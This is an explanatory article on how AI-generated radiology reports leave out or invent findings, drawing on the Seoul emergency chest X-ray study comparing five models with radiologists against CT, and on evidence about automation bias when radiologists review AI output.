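# Omissions and hallucinations in AI-generated radiology reports, and how grouping clinical questions exposes them

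## What a radiology report contains and how a machine-written one can be wrong

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading X-rays, CT scans and other medical images) describes what a scan shows for the doctor who asked for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now draft these reports straight from the image. The drafts usually read well, but their two main errors are leaving out things that are on the scan (omissions) and including statements that the scan does not support (hallucinations). Both errors tend to recur for particular kinds of finding. Researchers look for these patterns by comparing a model's report with the radiologist's report on the same scan. One method turns the two reports into clinical questions and groups the questions by subject.

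### What the report is for

The doctor who orders a scan, called the referrer, usually has a question in mind, such as whether a patient's breathlessness comes from pneumonia or heart failure, and treats the patient according to the answer. The *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, guidance from the American College of Radiology, the main US professional body, describes the final report as the definitive record of the examination and says the referrer shares the duty to obtain the result and act on it. It also recommends that patients have ready access to their reports. When a finding is too urgent for the usual channels, such as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung), the radiologist may need to telephone the referrer.

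The two main sections of most reports are the Findings, which describe what is visible, and the Impression, which gives the diagnostic conclusion. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The Findings might describe a little fluid on the right side and a normal-sized heart, while the Impression would name the effusion and add that nothing else looks acute. The closing section should answer the referrer's question directly, according to the British Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), though a short report on a plain X-ray may not need one.

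Much of a typical report describes what the scan does not show. In 6,000 reports on X-rays, CT and other scans, *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* found that 15% of the words belonged to negative or speculative statements unrelated to any abnormality. Some of these statements are habit, but a negative can be the most useful line in the report. If a patient arrives with sudden chest pain, an emergency doctor who reads "no pneumothorax" knows to look for another cause. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring generated reports, ranks "no pulmonary embolism" (no clot in the lung's arteries) as critical when the referrer ordered the scan to look for a clot, and ranks a negative that answers no clinical question as routine.

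Readers disagree about what it means when a report doesn't mention an organ. In *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, a survey in rural medicine, 63% of clinicians and 43% of radiologists agreed that leaving an organ out implies that the radiologist did not look at it closely, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 77.8% of clinicians wanted every organ system covered, normal or not. Professional guidance is also split. Of the six guidelines that *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* reviewed, only three recommend reporting normal findings, and the Royal College of Radiologists warns that lists of irrelevant negatives weaken a report and lead to unnecessary tests. Two good radiologists can therefore write correct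 reports on the same scan that list quite different normal findings, which makes it hard to grade a machine's report against a human one.

### How a model drafts a report

Machine-written reports come from vision–language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Their two main parts are an image encoder, which turns the scan into numbers, and a language model, which turns those numbers into sentences. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly standard way of building one at the company Harrison.ai. The language model first learns from radiology reports. The image encoder then trains on about six million examples of images with their reports, learning to match each image to its true description and to reject similarly worded descriptions that differ clinically. Finally, the developers join the two parts and train them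 on questions and answers about real cases. The finished model drafts a report piece by piece, with each piece depending on the image and the words already written.

Radiologists rarely work from one image alone. The Royal College of Radiologists expects them to have the patient's earlier scans and reports, and recommends access to medical records and laboratory results. Models often get much less. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients without giving them clinical information or earlier scans. Alzughaibi gave the model RadVLM a single frontal X-ray and had it write the Impression from its own Findings, so a mistake in the Findings could carry over into the Impression. Some models can use more information. Harrison.Rad 1.5 accepts earlier examinations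 and clinical context, although no regulator has cleared it for clinical use. A model given the earlier exam can write "unchanged since the last exam" after comparing the two, but a model given only the current image would be making the comparison up.

### Omissions and hallucinations

An omission is a finding that is present on the scan but that the generated report either does not mention or describes as absent. A hallucination is a statement in the generated report that the model's input does not support. For any single finding there are six possibilities:

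| | Report asserts the finding | Report denies the finding | Report is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present in the image** | Correct, if details such as side and size are right | False denial (an omission) | Silent omission |
| **Absent from the image** | False finding (a hallucination) | Correct normal statement | Usually harmless; a gap if the referrer asked about it |

The two omissions in the top row can mislead the referrer in different ways. If a report doesn't mention fluid around a lung, a careful referrer may ask about it, but one who reads "no pleural effusion" has little reason to. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, distinguish the two by having an AI judge sort each statement in one report as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the other. An explicit denial contradicts "left pleural effusion", while a report with no mention of effusion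 does not address it. A careless count could also include a false denial twice, as a missing finding and as an unsupported statement. Corbière and colleagues pair "moderate pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) with "no pulmonary edema" and count one error.

Some hallucinations do not fit in the table because they make no claim about whether a finding is in the image. The most common example is the prior-comparison hallucination, a phrase such as "unchanged since the last exam" from a model that received no earlier exam. The phrase may be true, but the model had no basis for it. Lim and colleagues found invented comparisons of this kind. They also found an invented statement about communication with a physician, in the report on a 26-year-old with a collapsed lung. Models pick up such phrases from the radiologists' reports in their training data, as *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023)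 noted of the Med-PaLM M model.

Researchers define "hallucination" and "omission" differently, which makes published rates hard to compare. Lim and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for information that no one could derive from a single frontal X-ray, so they count an invented pneumothorax as a false positive, not a hallucination. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, count the omission of essential information as a hallucination. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* uses "omission" for a finding that appears in the Findings section but not in the Impression of the same report.

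The table also assumes that someone knows what is in the image. Most evaluations use the radiologist's own report, the reference report, as an imperfect stand-in. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist reviewed 40 chest X-rays and found visible effusions, emphysema and enlarged hearts that the original reports had not stated explicitly. Many of the lung findings had appeared only as "stable findings". A model that correctly described one of these would seem to have invented it. Corbière and colleagues count a finding as absent if the reference report doesn't mention it. That is probably the only workable rule when there are only two reports to compare, but it will sometimes penalize a correct observation. Lim and colleagues avoided the problem for part of their study by checking findings against a CT scan from the same day.

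### Six categories of error

Radiologists who mark generated reports need a finer scheme than omission and hallucination. The usual one comes from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, who had six radiologists compare 200 candidate reports with their reference reports and count the errors under six headings:

- **False finding:** the candidate contains a finding that the reference does not.
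- **Omission of a finding.**
- **Wrong location or position,** such as an effusion on the wrong side.
- **Wrong severity,** such as "large" for "small".
- **Unsupported comparison:** the candidate mentions a comparison with an earlier exam that the reference does not contain.
- **Missing comparison:** the candidate leaves out a change since an earlier exam.

The radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately in each category. The candidates were real reports on other patients, which the researchers retrieved because they closely resembled the reference, so the error counts do not describe any model's output. *ReEvalMed* (2025) lists four automatic scoring methods that rely on these categories. The *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* extends the scheme to eight categories, including two for uncertainty. *ReXErr*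 (2024), a method for planting realistic errors in reports, adds a separate type for false negation, which the original six categories count as "omission".

### A worked example

The following pair of reports is invented. The model received one chest X-ray and no earlier exam.

**Reference report:** Small left pleural effusion. Calcified granuloma in the right upper lobe. Normal heart size. No pneumothorax.

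**Generated report:** Normal heart size. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Mild atelectasis at both lung bases, unchanged from prior.

A calcified granuloma is a small hardened scar, typically from an old infection. Atelectasis is partial collapse of lung tissue.

| Subject | Reference report | Generated report | Result | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart size | Normal | Normal | Correct | None |
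| Pneumothorax | Absent | Absent | Correct | None |
| Left pleural effusion | Present, small | Absent | False denial | Omission |
| Granuloma | Present | No mention | Silent omission | Omission |
| Atelectasis | No mention | Present, mild, both bases | False finding | False finding |
| Change since earlier exam | No mention | Unchanged | Prior-comparison hallucination | Unsupported comparison |

The generated report contains four errors. A radiologist would probably mark the denied effusion as significant and the granuloma as insignificant, since old calcified scars rarely need follow-up. The atelectasis is the least certain error. Lung next to an effusion often collapses a little, so the model may have detected a real finding that the radiologist did not think worth mentioning, and someone would have to check the image to know. "Unchanged" makes the denied effusion worse, because it suggests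 that nothing new has appeared when the fluid may be new. If the model had written "small right pleural effusion", it would have made an error of location, and "large left pleural effusion" would have been an error of severity.

### Precision, recall, sensitivity and specificity

Precision is the share of statements in the generated report that the reference report supports. The generated report makes five statements (normal heart, no effusion, no pneumothorax, atelectasis, unchanged), and the reference supports two of them, so precision is 2/5, or 40%. Recall is the share of statements in the reference report that the generated report conveys. It conveys two of four, so recall is 50%. Huang and colleagues use the same two ratios but replace each yes-or-no judgment with the judge's probability that the statement is supported.

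Low precision corresponds only roughly to hallucination, and low recall only roughly to omission, because the false "no effusion" lowers both numbers. Normal statements also inflate both scores. If only abnormalities count, the generated report has one, which is unsupported, and the reference has two, neither of which the generated report conveys. Precision and recall are then both zero.

Sensitivity and specificity come from the evaluation of diagnostic tests, and they require a fixed list of findings and a decision on which are truly present. Sensitivity is the share of present findings that the report lists as present. Specificity is the share of absent findings that the report does not list as present. If the effusion and granuloma are present, and an enlarged heart, pneumothorax and atelectasis are absent, sensitivity is 0/2 and specificity is 2/3, or 67%. Adding ten diseases that the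 patient does not have and neither report mentions raises specificity to 12/13, or 92%, although both reports are unchanged.

For this reason researchers usually calculate sensitivity and specificity for one finding at a time, over many patients. In the study by Lim and colleagues, CT showed a pneumothorax in nine patients, and Alibaba's model Lingshu reported none of them, a sensitivity of zero. Its specificity was 99.6%, but a model that hardly ever reports a pneumothorax can easily achieve that. Neither figure distinguishes reports that denied the pneumothorax from reports that left it out.

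### When an error is systematic

An error is systematic when it recurs for the same kind of finding, so someone who knows the model could predict it before reading the report. A single missed granuloma is little evidence of a systematic error. If a model missed granulomas in 40 of 50 patients who had them but found effusions in 45 of 50 patients with effusions, it would probably miss the next granuloma too.

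Lingshu under-reports one finding and over-reports another. It missed all nine pneumothoraces, whereas it caught 65 of 75 enlarged hearts but also reported an enlarged heart in 155 of the 403 patients who did not have one. With only nine cases, its true sensitivity to pneumothorax could still be as high as about a third. The images were probably not to blame, because AIRead, another of the five models, found seven of the nine pneumothoraces on the same X-rays. The training text partly explains such patterns. *ReportQA* (2026) found that models writing whole reports tend to call most findings absent even when they receive no image.

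Raw error counts can be misleading because they partly reflect how common each finding is. *CogRad* (2026), a study of a report-writing system, lists pneumothorax, pleural effusion, lung opacity and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) among the findings its system most often hallucinated and also among those it most often missed. These findings dominate the dataset, so they would probably top both lists even if the system were equally error-prone on every finding. A fair comparison between findings needs an error rate, which is the number of times the system made the error divided by the number of scans on which it could have made it.

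## What radiologists find when they mark generated reports

To work out an error rate for a finding, researchers have to know which patients had it. In the study by Lim and colleagues, every patient had a CT scan on the same day as the chest X-ray, and CT shows the heart and lungs in far more detail. The researchers could therefore count how often each of the five models and the hospital's own radiologists left out a finding or reported one that was not there. Three radiologists also marked every report without being told its source.

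### The Seoul emergency study

The patients came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital between January 2022 and April 2025. Of 1,037 adults who had both scans, the researchers kept 478 who had fever, chills or respiratory symptoms and a suitable X-ray report. The median age was 67, and nearly half were short of breath. Each X-ray had one report written by a radiologist at the time and one from each of the five models. Besides Alibaba's Lingshu, the models were AIRead from the Korean company Soombit.ai, Google DeepMind's MedGemma, Microsoft's MAIRA-2 and Harvard's MedVersa.

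Three thoracic radiologists marked all six reports while viewing the X-ray, giving 1,434 ratings per source. They scored accuracy with RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale. A score of 1 means the rater agrees with the report, 2 means it contains an understandable miss, and 3 means it contains an unacceptable one. The letter "b" marks misses that are likely to matter clinically. In the table, "serious disagreement" means a 3b, and "any significant disagreement" means a 2b or a 3b.

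| Source | Median length in words | Serious disagreement | Any significant disagreement | Usable with minor edits at most | Hallucination (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
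| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

AIRead received the worst mark less than half as often as the radiologists did, and Lingshu received it three times as often as they did. A reader could not tell this from Lingshu's prose, since raters called its language clear in 88.0% of ratings, compared with 78.1% for the radiologists. However, the raters agreed with one another about clarity no better than chance.

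The raters also often disagreed about errors. Lim and colleagues calculated a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 for the worst mark, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They published how often all three raters gave the same verdict, and those figures imply that all three gave the worst mark to at most 3 of 478 reports by AIRead, at most 21 by the radiologists, and between 82 and 143 by Lingshu. Most of the worst marks for AIRead and the radiologists came from only one or two raters.

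### Hallucination in a narrow sense

Under the study's definition, raters marked as hallucinations only information that a single frontal X-ray cannot supply. This includes measurements, because the image carried no scale. False findings count instead in the disagreement ratings and the check against CT.

Two of the published cases show the difference between false positives and hallucinations. For a 66-year-old woman with fever, Lingshu reported a breathing tube that was not there. For a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort, MedVersa reported a pneumothorax he did not have. The researchers classed both as false positives. Lingshu's report on the same man made comparisons with an earlier exam that the model had never received, and these were classed as hallucinations.

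The last column is a misleading measure of how often models make things up, especially for MedGemma. MedGemma's hallucination rate was 5.4%, but it reported a lung opacity in 116 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none.

The radiologists' 0.1% hallucination rate isn't a good baseline either, because the study's design nearly guaranteed a low rate. The researchers had already excluded 19 patients whose radiologist had compared the X-ray with an earlier one, and they left three more out of this analysis because the original reports contained measurements. Only one hallucination rating remained, which they attributed to a rater mistaking a false positive for a hallucination.

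### Results finding by finding

To check the reports against CT, a thoracic radiologist reviewed each CT scan for 15 abnormalities, and a separate language model trained to label reports extracted the abnormalities listed in each X-ray report. In the table below, each cell gives the sensitivity, followed by the share of patients without the finding whose report listed it. Lung opacity means an area that looks whiter than it should, from a faint haze to dense consolidation. Miliary nodules are many tiny nodules scattered through both lungs, a typical sign of tuberculosis that has spread through the blood.

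| Finding | Patients with it on CT | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 43% / 3% | 68% / 8% | 72% / 25% | 44% / 9% | 48% / 3% | 21% / 10% |
| Lung opacity | 257 | 61% / 15% | 78% / 29% | 77% / 52% | 51% / 17% | 39% / 13% | 16% / 11% |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 21% / 3% | 37% / 13% | 27% / 17% | 7% / 2% | 4% / 2% | 1% / 1% |
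| Pneumothorax | 9 | 78% / <1% | 78% / 0% | 22% / 2% | 56% / <1% | 44% / 1% | 0% / <1% |
| Miliary nodules | 10 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The two figures in a cell have to be read together. MedGemma and AIRead found almost the same share of lung opacities, but MedGemma also reported an opacity in about half of the patients who had none. Lingshu reported an opacity in 16% of the patients who had one and 11% of those who did not, so a mention of opacity in its reports is very weak evidence that the patient has one.

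The bottom two rows are based on very few patients. Of the nine pneumothoraces, Lingshu found none, MedGemma found two, and AIRead and the radiologists each found seven. Finding seven of nine is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between 40% and 97%. MedGemma also reported nine pneumothoraces in patients whose CT showed none, so a pneumothorax in its reports was wrong more often than right. Neither the models nor the radiologists found any of the ten cases of miliary nodules.

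Adding up the first three rows shows which way each source tends to err. Together those findings were present 571 times.

- Lingshu missed 485 and reported 53 that were absent.
- MedVersa missed 369 and reported 43 that were absent.
- MAIRA-2 missed 343 and reported 69 that were absent.
- The radiologists missed 305 and reported 51 that were absent.
- MedGemma missed 199 and reported 248 that were absent.
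- AIRead missed 192 and reported 133 that were absent.

Some of MedGemma's false findings may be conditions that it listed only as possibilities. For a 26-year-old man with a large pneumothorax, it described the collapsed lung as a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation, and a labelling program could count any of those as a finding.

Enlarged hearts show the opposite pattern in all five models, not only Lingshu. Each model falsely reported more enlarged hearts (51 to 155 among the 403 patients without one) than it missed (10 to 23 among the 75 patients with one). The radiologists listed an enlarged heart for only 16 of those 75 patients, and for seven patients who did not have one.

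### What CT as the standard does to these numbers

CT shows findings that a chest X-ray cannot, so checking X-ray reports against CT lowers the measured sensitivity of radiologists and models alike. The researchers counted nodules of 4 mm or more, though a 4 mm nodule is usually invisible on an X-ray. CT also showed fluid around the heart in 59 patients, and of the six sources only MedGemma listed any of these cases (three, along with eight false ones). CT showed emphysema in 84 patients, and the radiologists listed it in five. Lim and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated sensitivity for emphysema, miliary nodules and free air in the abdomen for this reason. It would be unfair to count the ten miliary cases as omissions by a model if no one could have seen them on the X-ray.

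The radiologists' results are a rough guide to what was visible on the X-rays. They judged 156 of the 478 X-rays normal, but only 78 of the CT scans were normal, so at least half of the patients with a normal X-ray report had a finding on CT. The radiologists' sensitivity for nodules was 21%, so AIRead's 37% looks better by comparison. The comparison doesn't improve the results for MAIRA-2, MedVersa and Lingshu (7%, 4% and 1%), because the radiologists found nodules that those models missed on the same images.

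The guide is loose, though. Korean reports have a median of five words, which leaves little room for anything except the main finding. A radiologist who reports a pneumonia may have seen an enlarged heart and left it out as unimportant, but the check against CT counts that as a miss. This may be one reason the radiologists listed so few enlarged hearts. Another may be that half of the patients had an X-ray taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it is. A model that calls such a heart enlarged may be describing the image accurately.

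The radiologists were not working in normal conditions either. Trainees read most of the X-rays until February 2024, when a nationwide strike by junior doctors left the work to board-certified radiologists, who covered emergency shifts on top of their usual duties. Raters seriously disagreed with 13.3% of the reports from the first period and 15.8% of those from the second. Both rates are well above the 3% to 5% that Alzughaibi gives as the everyday rate of discrepancies in radiology reports. The comparison is loose, because the patients in Seoul were ill enough to need a same-day CT and thoracic specialists were rating reports by general radiologists on emergency cover. The results may also be biased in the radiologists' favour, since some may have finalized the X-ray report after seeing the CT.

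### The maker of the best-scoring model

Two of the study's senior authors have a stake in AIRead through Soombit.ai. Lim and colleagues disclose that Saehoon Kim is the company's chief technical officer, Hyungjin Kim is its medical director, and both are shareholders. Both helped conceive the study and design its methods. Woo Hyeon Lim, who has no tie to the company, controlled the data and did the analysis. The three raters, including Lim, declared no links to Soombit.ai, but they work in the same hospital department as Hyungjin Kim.

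The test conditions suited AIRead better than the other models, though there is no sign that anyone tampered with the ratings, and AIRead's lead also appears in the check against CT. According to Lim and colleagues, AIRead trained on X-rays and reports from 11 large Korean hospitals as well as American ones, and its ten-word reports resemble what Korean radiologists write. The researchers gave MedGemma the instruction "Describe this X-ray", which does not ask for a radiology report, and used its small version because the larger one was not yet available. MAIRA-2 normally takes a side view, an earlier exam and the reason for the scan as input, but all of those fields were blank. Blinding was probably also incomplete, because a rater who had seen a few 275-word reports could recognize the next one.

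AIRead's advantage over the radiologists comes partly from reporting more findings. It found 113 more effusions, opacities and nodules than they did, but also reported 82 more that were not there. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary follow-up scan is compared with a missed pneumonia, and the study did not follow patients to find out. The result is promising for one model at one hospital, but a test by a group with no connection to the company would be more useful than a second study of the same kind. The four open models date from 2024 and 2025, so their figures do not show what their makers can build now.

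### Other studies of generated reports

An earlier version of AIRead did not beat radiologists. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review of 101 studies, report results from a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, in which readers made 8,580 judgments of the model's chest X-ray reports and 8,580 of radiologists' reports. Readers accepted the model's reports in 70.5% of judgments and the radiologists' in 73.3%. They marked missed findings in 18.5% of judgments of the model's reports and 17.8% of the radiologists', and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. The same readers judged the same cases repeatedly, so the judgments are not independent, and gaps this small may mean little.

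An older and much smaller review also found that omissions were the main problem. For *MAIRA-2* (2024), Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues asked one thoracic radiologist to review 20 randomly chosen drafts by the model and accept, edit, delete or add sentences. The radiologist accepted 123 of the 135 sentences unchanged and made 25 corrections. Fifteen of these were for omissions, two of them clinically significant. The radiologist compared the drafts to the work of a junior to mid-level trainee and considered them acceptable as first drafts for someone more senior to check.

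Two significant errors in 20 reports is a lower rate than the 24.5% rate of serious disagreement that the same model had in Seoul, but with so few reports, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The 20 reports were also generated from a collection of American X-rays that had supplied part of the model's training data, and most patients in its test set had a side view as well.

In the same paper, Bannur and colleagues tested how often models invent comparisons with earlier exams. A version of MAIRA-2 trained without earlier exams mentioned comparisons in close to 75% of its reports, about as often as radiologists did in the training collection. A version trained with earlier exams made significantly fewer such claims when the researchers withheld those exams. A hallucination rate can therefore depend heavily on the inputs a model receives in training and in use, and MAIRA-2's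 17.4% in Seoul applies to a model working without its usual inputs.

A simple error count gives a missed pneumothorax the same weight as an unnecessary remark about an earlier exam. To address this, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, defined 12 types of error and worked with physicians to rate the clinical risk of each as low, medium or high. Their score, CREST (Clinical Risk-weighted Error Score for Text-generation), weights errors by risk. They applied the scheme to three models, DeepSeek VL2, CXR-LLaVA and CheXagent, on 685 expert-annotated cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital.

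If a high-risk error counts 5 points and a low-risk one counts 1, a report with one high-risk omission scores worse than a report with four low-risk errors, although a plain count would rank them the other way round. Choosing the weights is a clinical judgment, and different weights can change which model ranks best. Guan and colleagues also found that the risk profile of the models' errors varied with the patient's condition, which fits the finding-by-finding results from Seoul.

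RADPEER raters judge case by case whether an error is significant when they choose between "a" and "b". They can therefore consider the patient, for example by marking a small effusion as significant in someone with cancer, but they often disagree, as the Seoul figures show. Assigning a fixed risk level to each type of error is more consistent but doesn't account for the individual patient.

There is less evidence on CT and MRI than on chest X-rays. Of the 101 studies in the systematic review, 36 covered chest X-rays, 11 covered CT or related scans and 10 covered MRI. In 2025, Li and colleagues studied a model that writes reports on brain CT scans, and readers could not tell 49 of 66 generated reports from human ones. This was a test of style, and a report that reads exactly like a radiologist's can still leave out a small bleed.

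*Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* comes closer to counting errors, although its models had to name a diagnosis from brain and spine images and a case description, not draft a report. Raters sorted the errors by type and agreed well (kappa 0.72). The stronger models, Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o1, overlooked pathology at rates of 27% and 25% and described the images inaccurately at rates of 35% and 43%. Qwen 2.5 invented findings at a rate of 42%. These general-purpose models are now about two years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the mix of errors differed between models much as it did in Seoul.

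### Where the studies agree and why their rates do not line up

Missed findings are usually more common than invented ones in chest X-ray reports, including those written by humans. The radiologist who corrected MAIRA-2's reports found this pattern, as did Hong and colleagues' readers, and it held by a wide margin for four of the six sources in Seoul. The clear exceptions are MedGemma's false opacities and the models' false reports of enlarged hearts, and neither would show up in an average over all findings.

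The published rates are also hard to compare. Huang and colleagues wanted to pool omission and false-finding rates in their review but could not, because no two studies had measured the same outcome in a compatible way. Their term "commission error" covers any unsupported or hallucinated finding, so it would include MedGemma's false opacities, which the Seoul definition of hallucination excludes. Rates of "5.4% hallucinations" and "52% false opacities" could therefore describe the same model on the same patients.

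The figures in these studies have different denominators. The 15 omissions in the MAIRA-2 review are 60% of the corrections, or 0.75 per report. Neither figure is a sensitivity, which would require the number of findings that were present. Hong and colleagues' 18.5% is a share of reader judgments, while the percentages in the table of findings are shares of patients. Preference ratings don't measure error rates. In a 2025 study by Tanno and colleagues, at least half of the raters judged the model's chest X-ray report as good as or better than the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another, but both kinds of report contained clinically significant errors.

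The reviewers judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias. One recurring weakness was how studies handled reports that a model failed to produce or that were unusable. All 68 technical validation studies were at high or serious risk on this point, so a model that often produced nothing usable could still have a low published error rate.

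## Whether radiologists catch the errors, and what a missed one costs

The error rates in the previous section are for uncorrected drafts. In normal use, a radiologist checks the draft against the images, edits it and signs it, so an error reaches the patient only if the radiologist fails to correct it. There is little evidence on how often that happens. Most of it comes from studies of software that marks suspicious areas on images, and only a few studies have looked at radiologists working from drafted text.

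### From the draft to the patient

If an AI draft omits a breathless patient's pneumothorax and the radiologist signs the draft unchanged, the emergency doctor may look for another cause or send the patient home. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes two delays of this kind at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, though an AI draft caused neither. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist had reread the X-ray. Another patient was in hospital with suspected pneumonia, and staff noticed the pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped suddenly, 11 hours after the X-ray. The hospital's own AI system had flagged both X-rays, but clinicians didn't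 see the alerts because the system was running in a silent test.

An invented nodule usually leads to a CT scan, which brings the patient some extra radiation and a period of worry. In most cases the CT rules the nodule out. It may also show another small, probably harmless finding that doctors then feel obliged to follow with more scans or, occasionally, a biopsy, which can itself cause a pneumothorax. These harms are small per patient but can add up. In the study by Lim and colleagues, about 60 patients might have had a needless CT if their doctors had acted on MedGemma's false nodules.

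Radiologists seem to regard many invented findings as harmless. Corbière and colleagues planted errors in reports, all meant to be clinically significant, and asked four radiologists to mark them. The radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant. The share was 83% in reports with one or two planted errors and 65% in those with five to seven. Nobody acted on the reports, so the study didn't measure actual harm. Which finding is wrong probably matters more than whether it was invented or omitted. An invented pneumothorax could lead a doctor to put a chest tube into an unstable patient who doesn't need one, while a missed granuloma usually does no harm.

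### Why an omission is harder to check for

A radiologist can check a false statement against the image. If the draft mentions a nodule in the right upper lobe, the radiologist can look there, see nothing and delete the sentence. An omission gives no hint of where to look, so the radiologist can find it only by searching the whole image, as if there were no draft. This suggests that a draft can safely save radiologists time on typing but not on examining the image. If they search less because the draft seems complete, the errors they miss will mostly be omissions.

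A false denial is somewhere in between. The radiologist could check "No pneumothorax" because it is on the page, but it appears among similar lines that are nearly all correct.

One objection is that many radiologists are already used to overwriting a template that lists every organ as normal. Such a template includes "no pneumothorax" even for patients who have one. The difference, if there is one, is that radiologists know the template isn't based on the image. A draft that correctly describes an effusion and a pacemaker gives them some reason to believe its "no pneumothorax" as well. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence automation bias.

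### Evidence from software that marks images

The most direct test of the argument comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice while a camera tracked their eyes. They read first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's software, which outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked a false alarm in another 14. The full study appeared in *Radiology* on 14 July 2026.

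When the software missed the cancer, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. False alarms didn't mislead readers in the same way. In the 14 cases where the software raised a false alarm, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers correctly cleared more of these cases when they saw the software's wrong marks.

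Another possible explanation is that readers simply became less willing to call women back in the second round, which would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The software may have encouraged this by showing a score with each mark. In one published example, a normal mammogram carried marks scored at 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked a suspicious area fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. All ten readers did the unaided round first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of seeing the cases again.

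The gaze results are weaker evidence than the sensitivity figures. On the cancers the software missed, readers using AI made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 without it. Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers' abstract reports the shorter fixations for the false alarms, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports them for the missed cancers. Differences of about 5% seem too small to explain the loss of almost half the cancers readers had found unaided. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was nothing. A separate eye-tracking study, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, did find that radiologists with AI spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the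 breast.

The size of the drop may not carry over to clinics. The software was wrong on nearly half the cases, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience working with AI. Readers who use a tool that is nearly always right may trust it more than these readers did. Above all, Taib and colleagues tested marks on an image, not drafted text. The words "no pneumothorax" in a draft might persuade a radiologist more or less than the absence of an outline.

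A small pilot on chest X-rays suggests that AI omissions affect some radiologists much more than others. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists read X-rays with and without simulated AI boxes. On X-rays where the boxes left out a real finding, one radiologist's accuracy was 67% without the boxes and 17% with them. The other two did slightly better with the boxes (67% instead of 58%, and 58% instead of 42%). The first radiologist also agreed with the AI on 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. All three followed the AI more often when it missed a finding than when it marked a false one, but two of them would have missed many of those findings anyway. The accuracy figures come from about a dozen X-rays.

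Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

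*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* fits the other results least well. When the first reader was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that first reader was an AI rather than a colleague. Radiologists may be more sceptical of a machine than of each other, at least when their job is explicitly to give a second opinion. The role is less clear for a radiologist editing a draft, who both checks it and writes the final report.

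### Radiologists correcting drafts with planted errors

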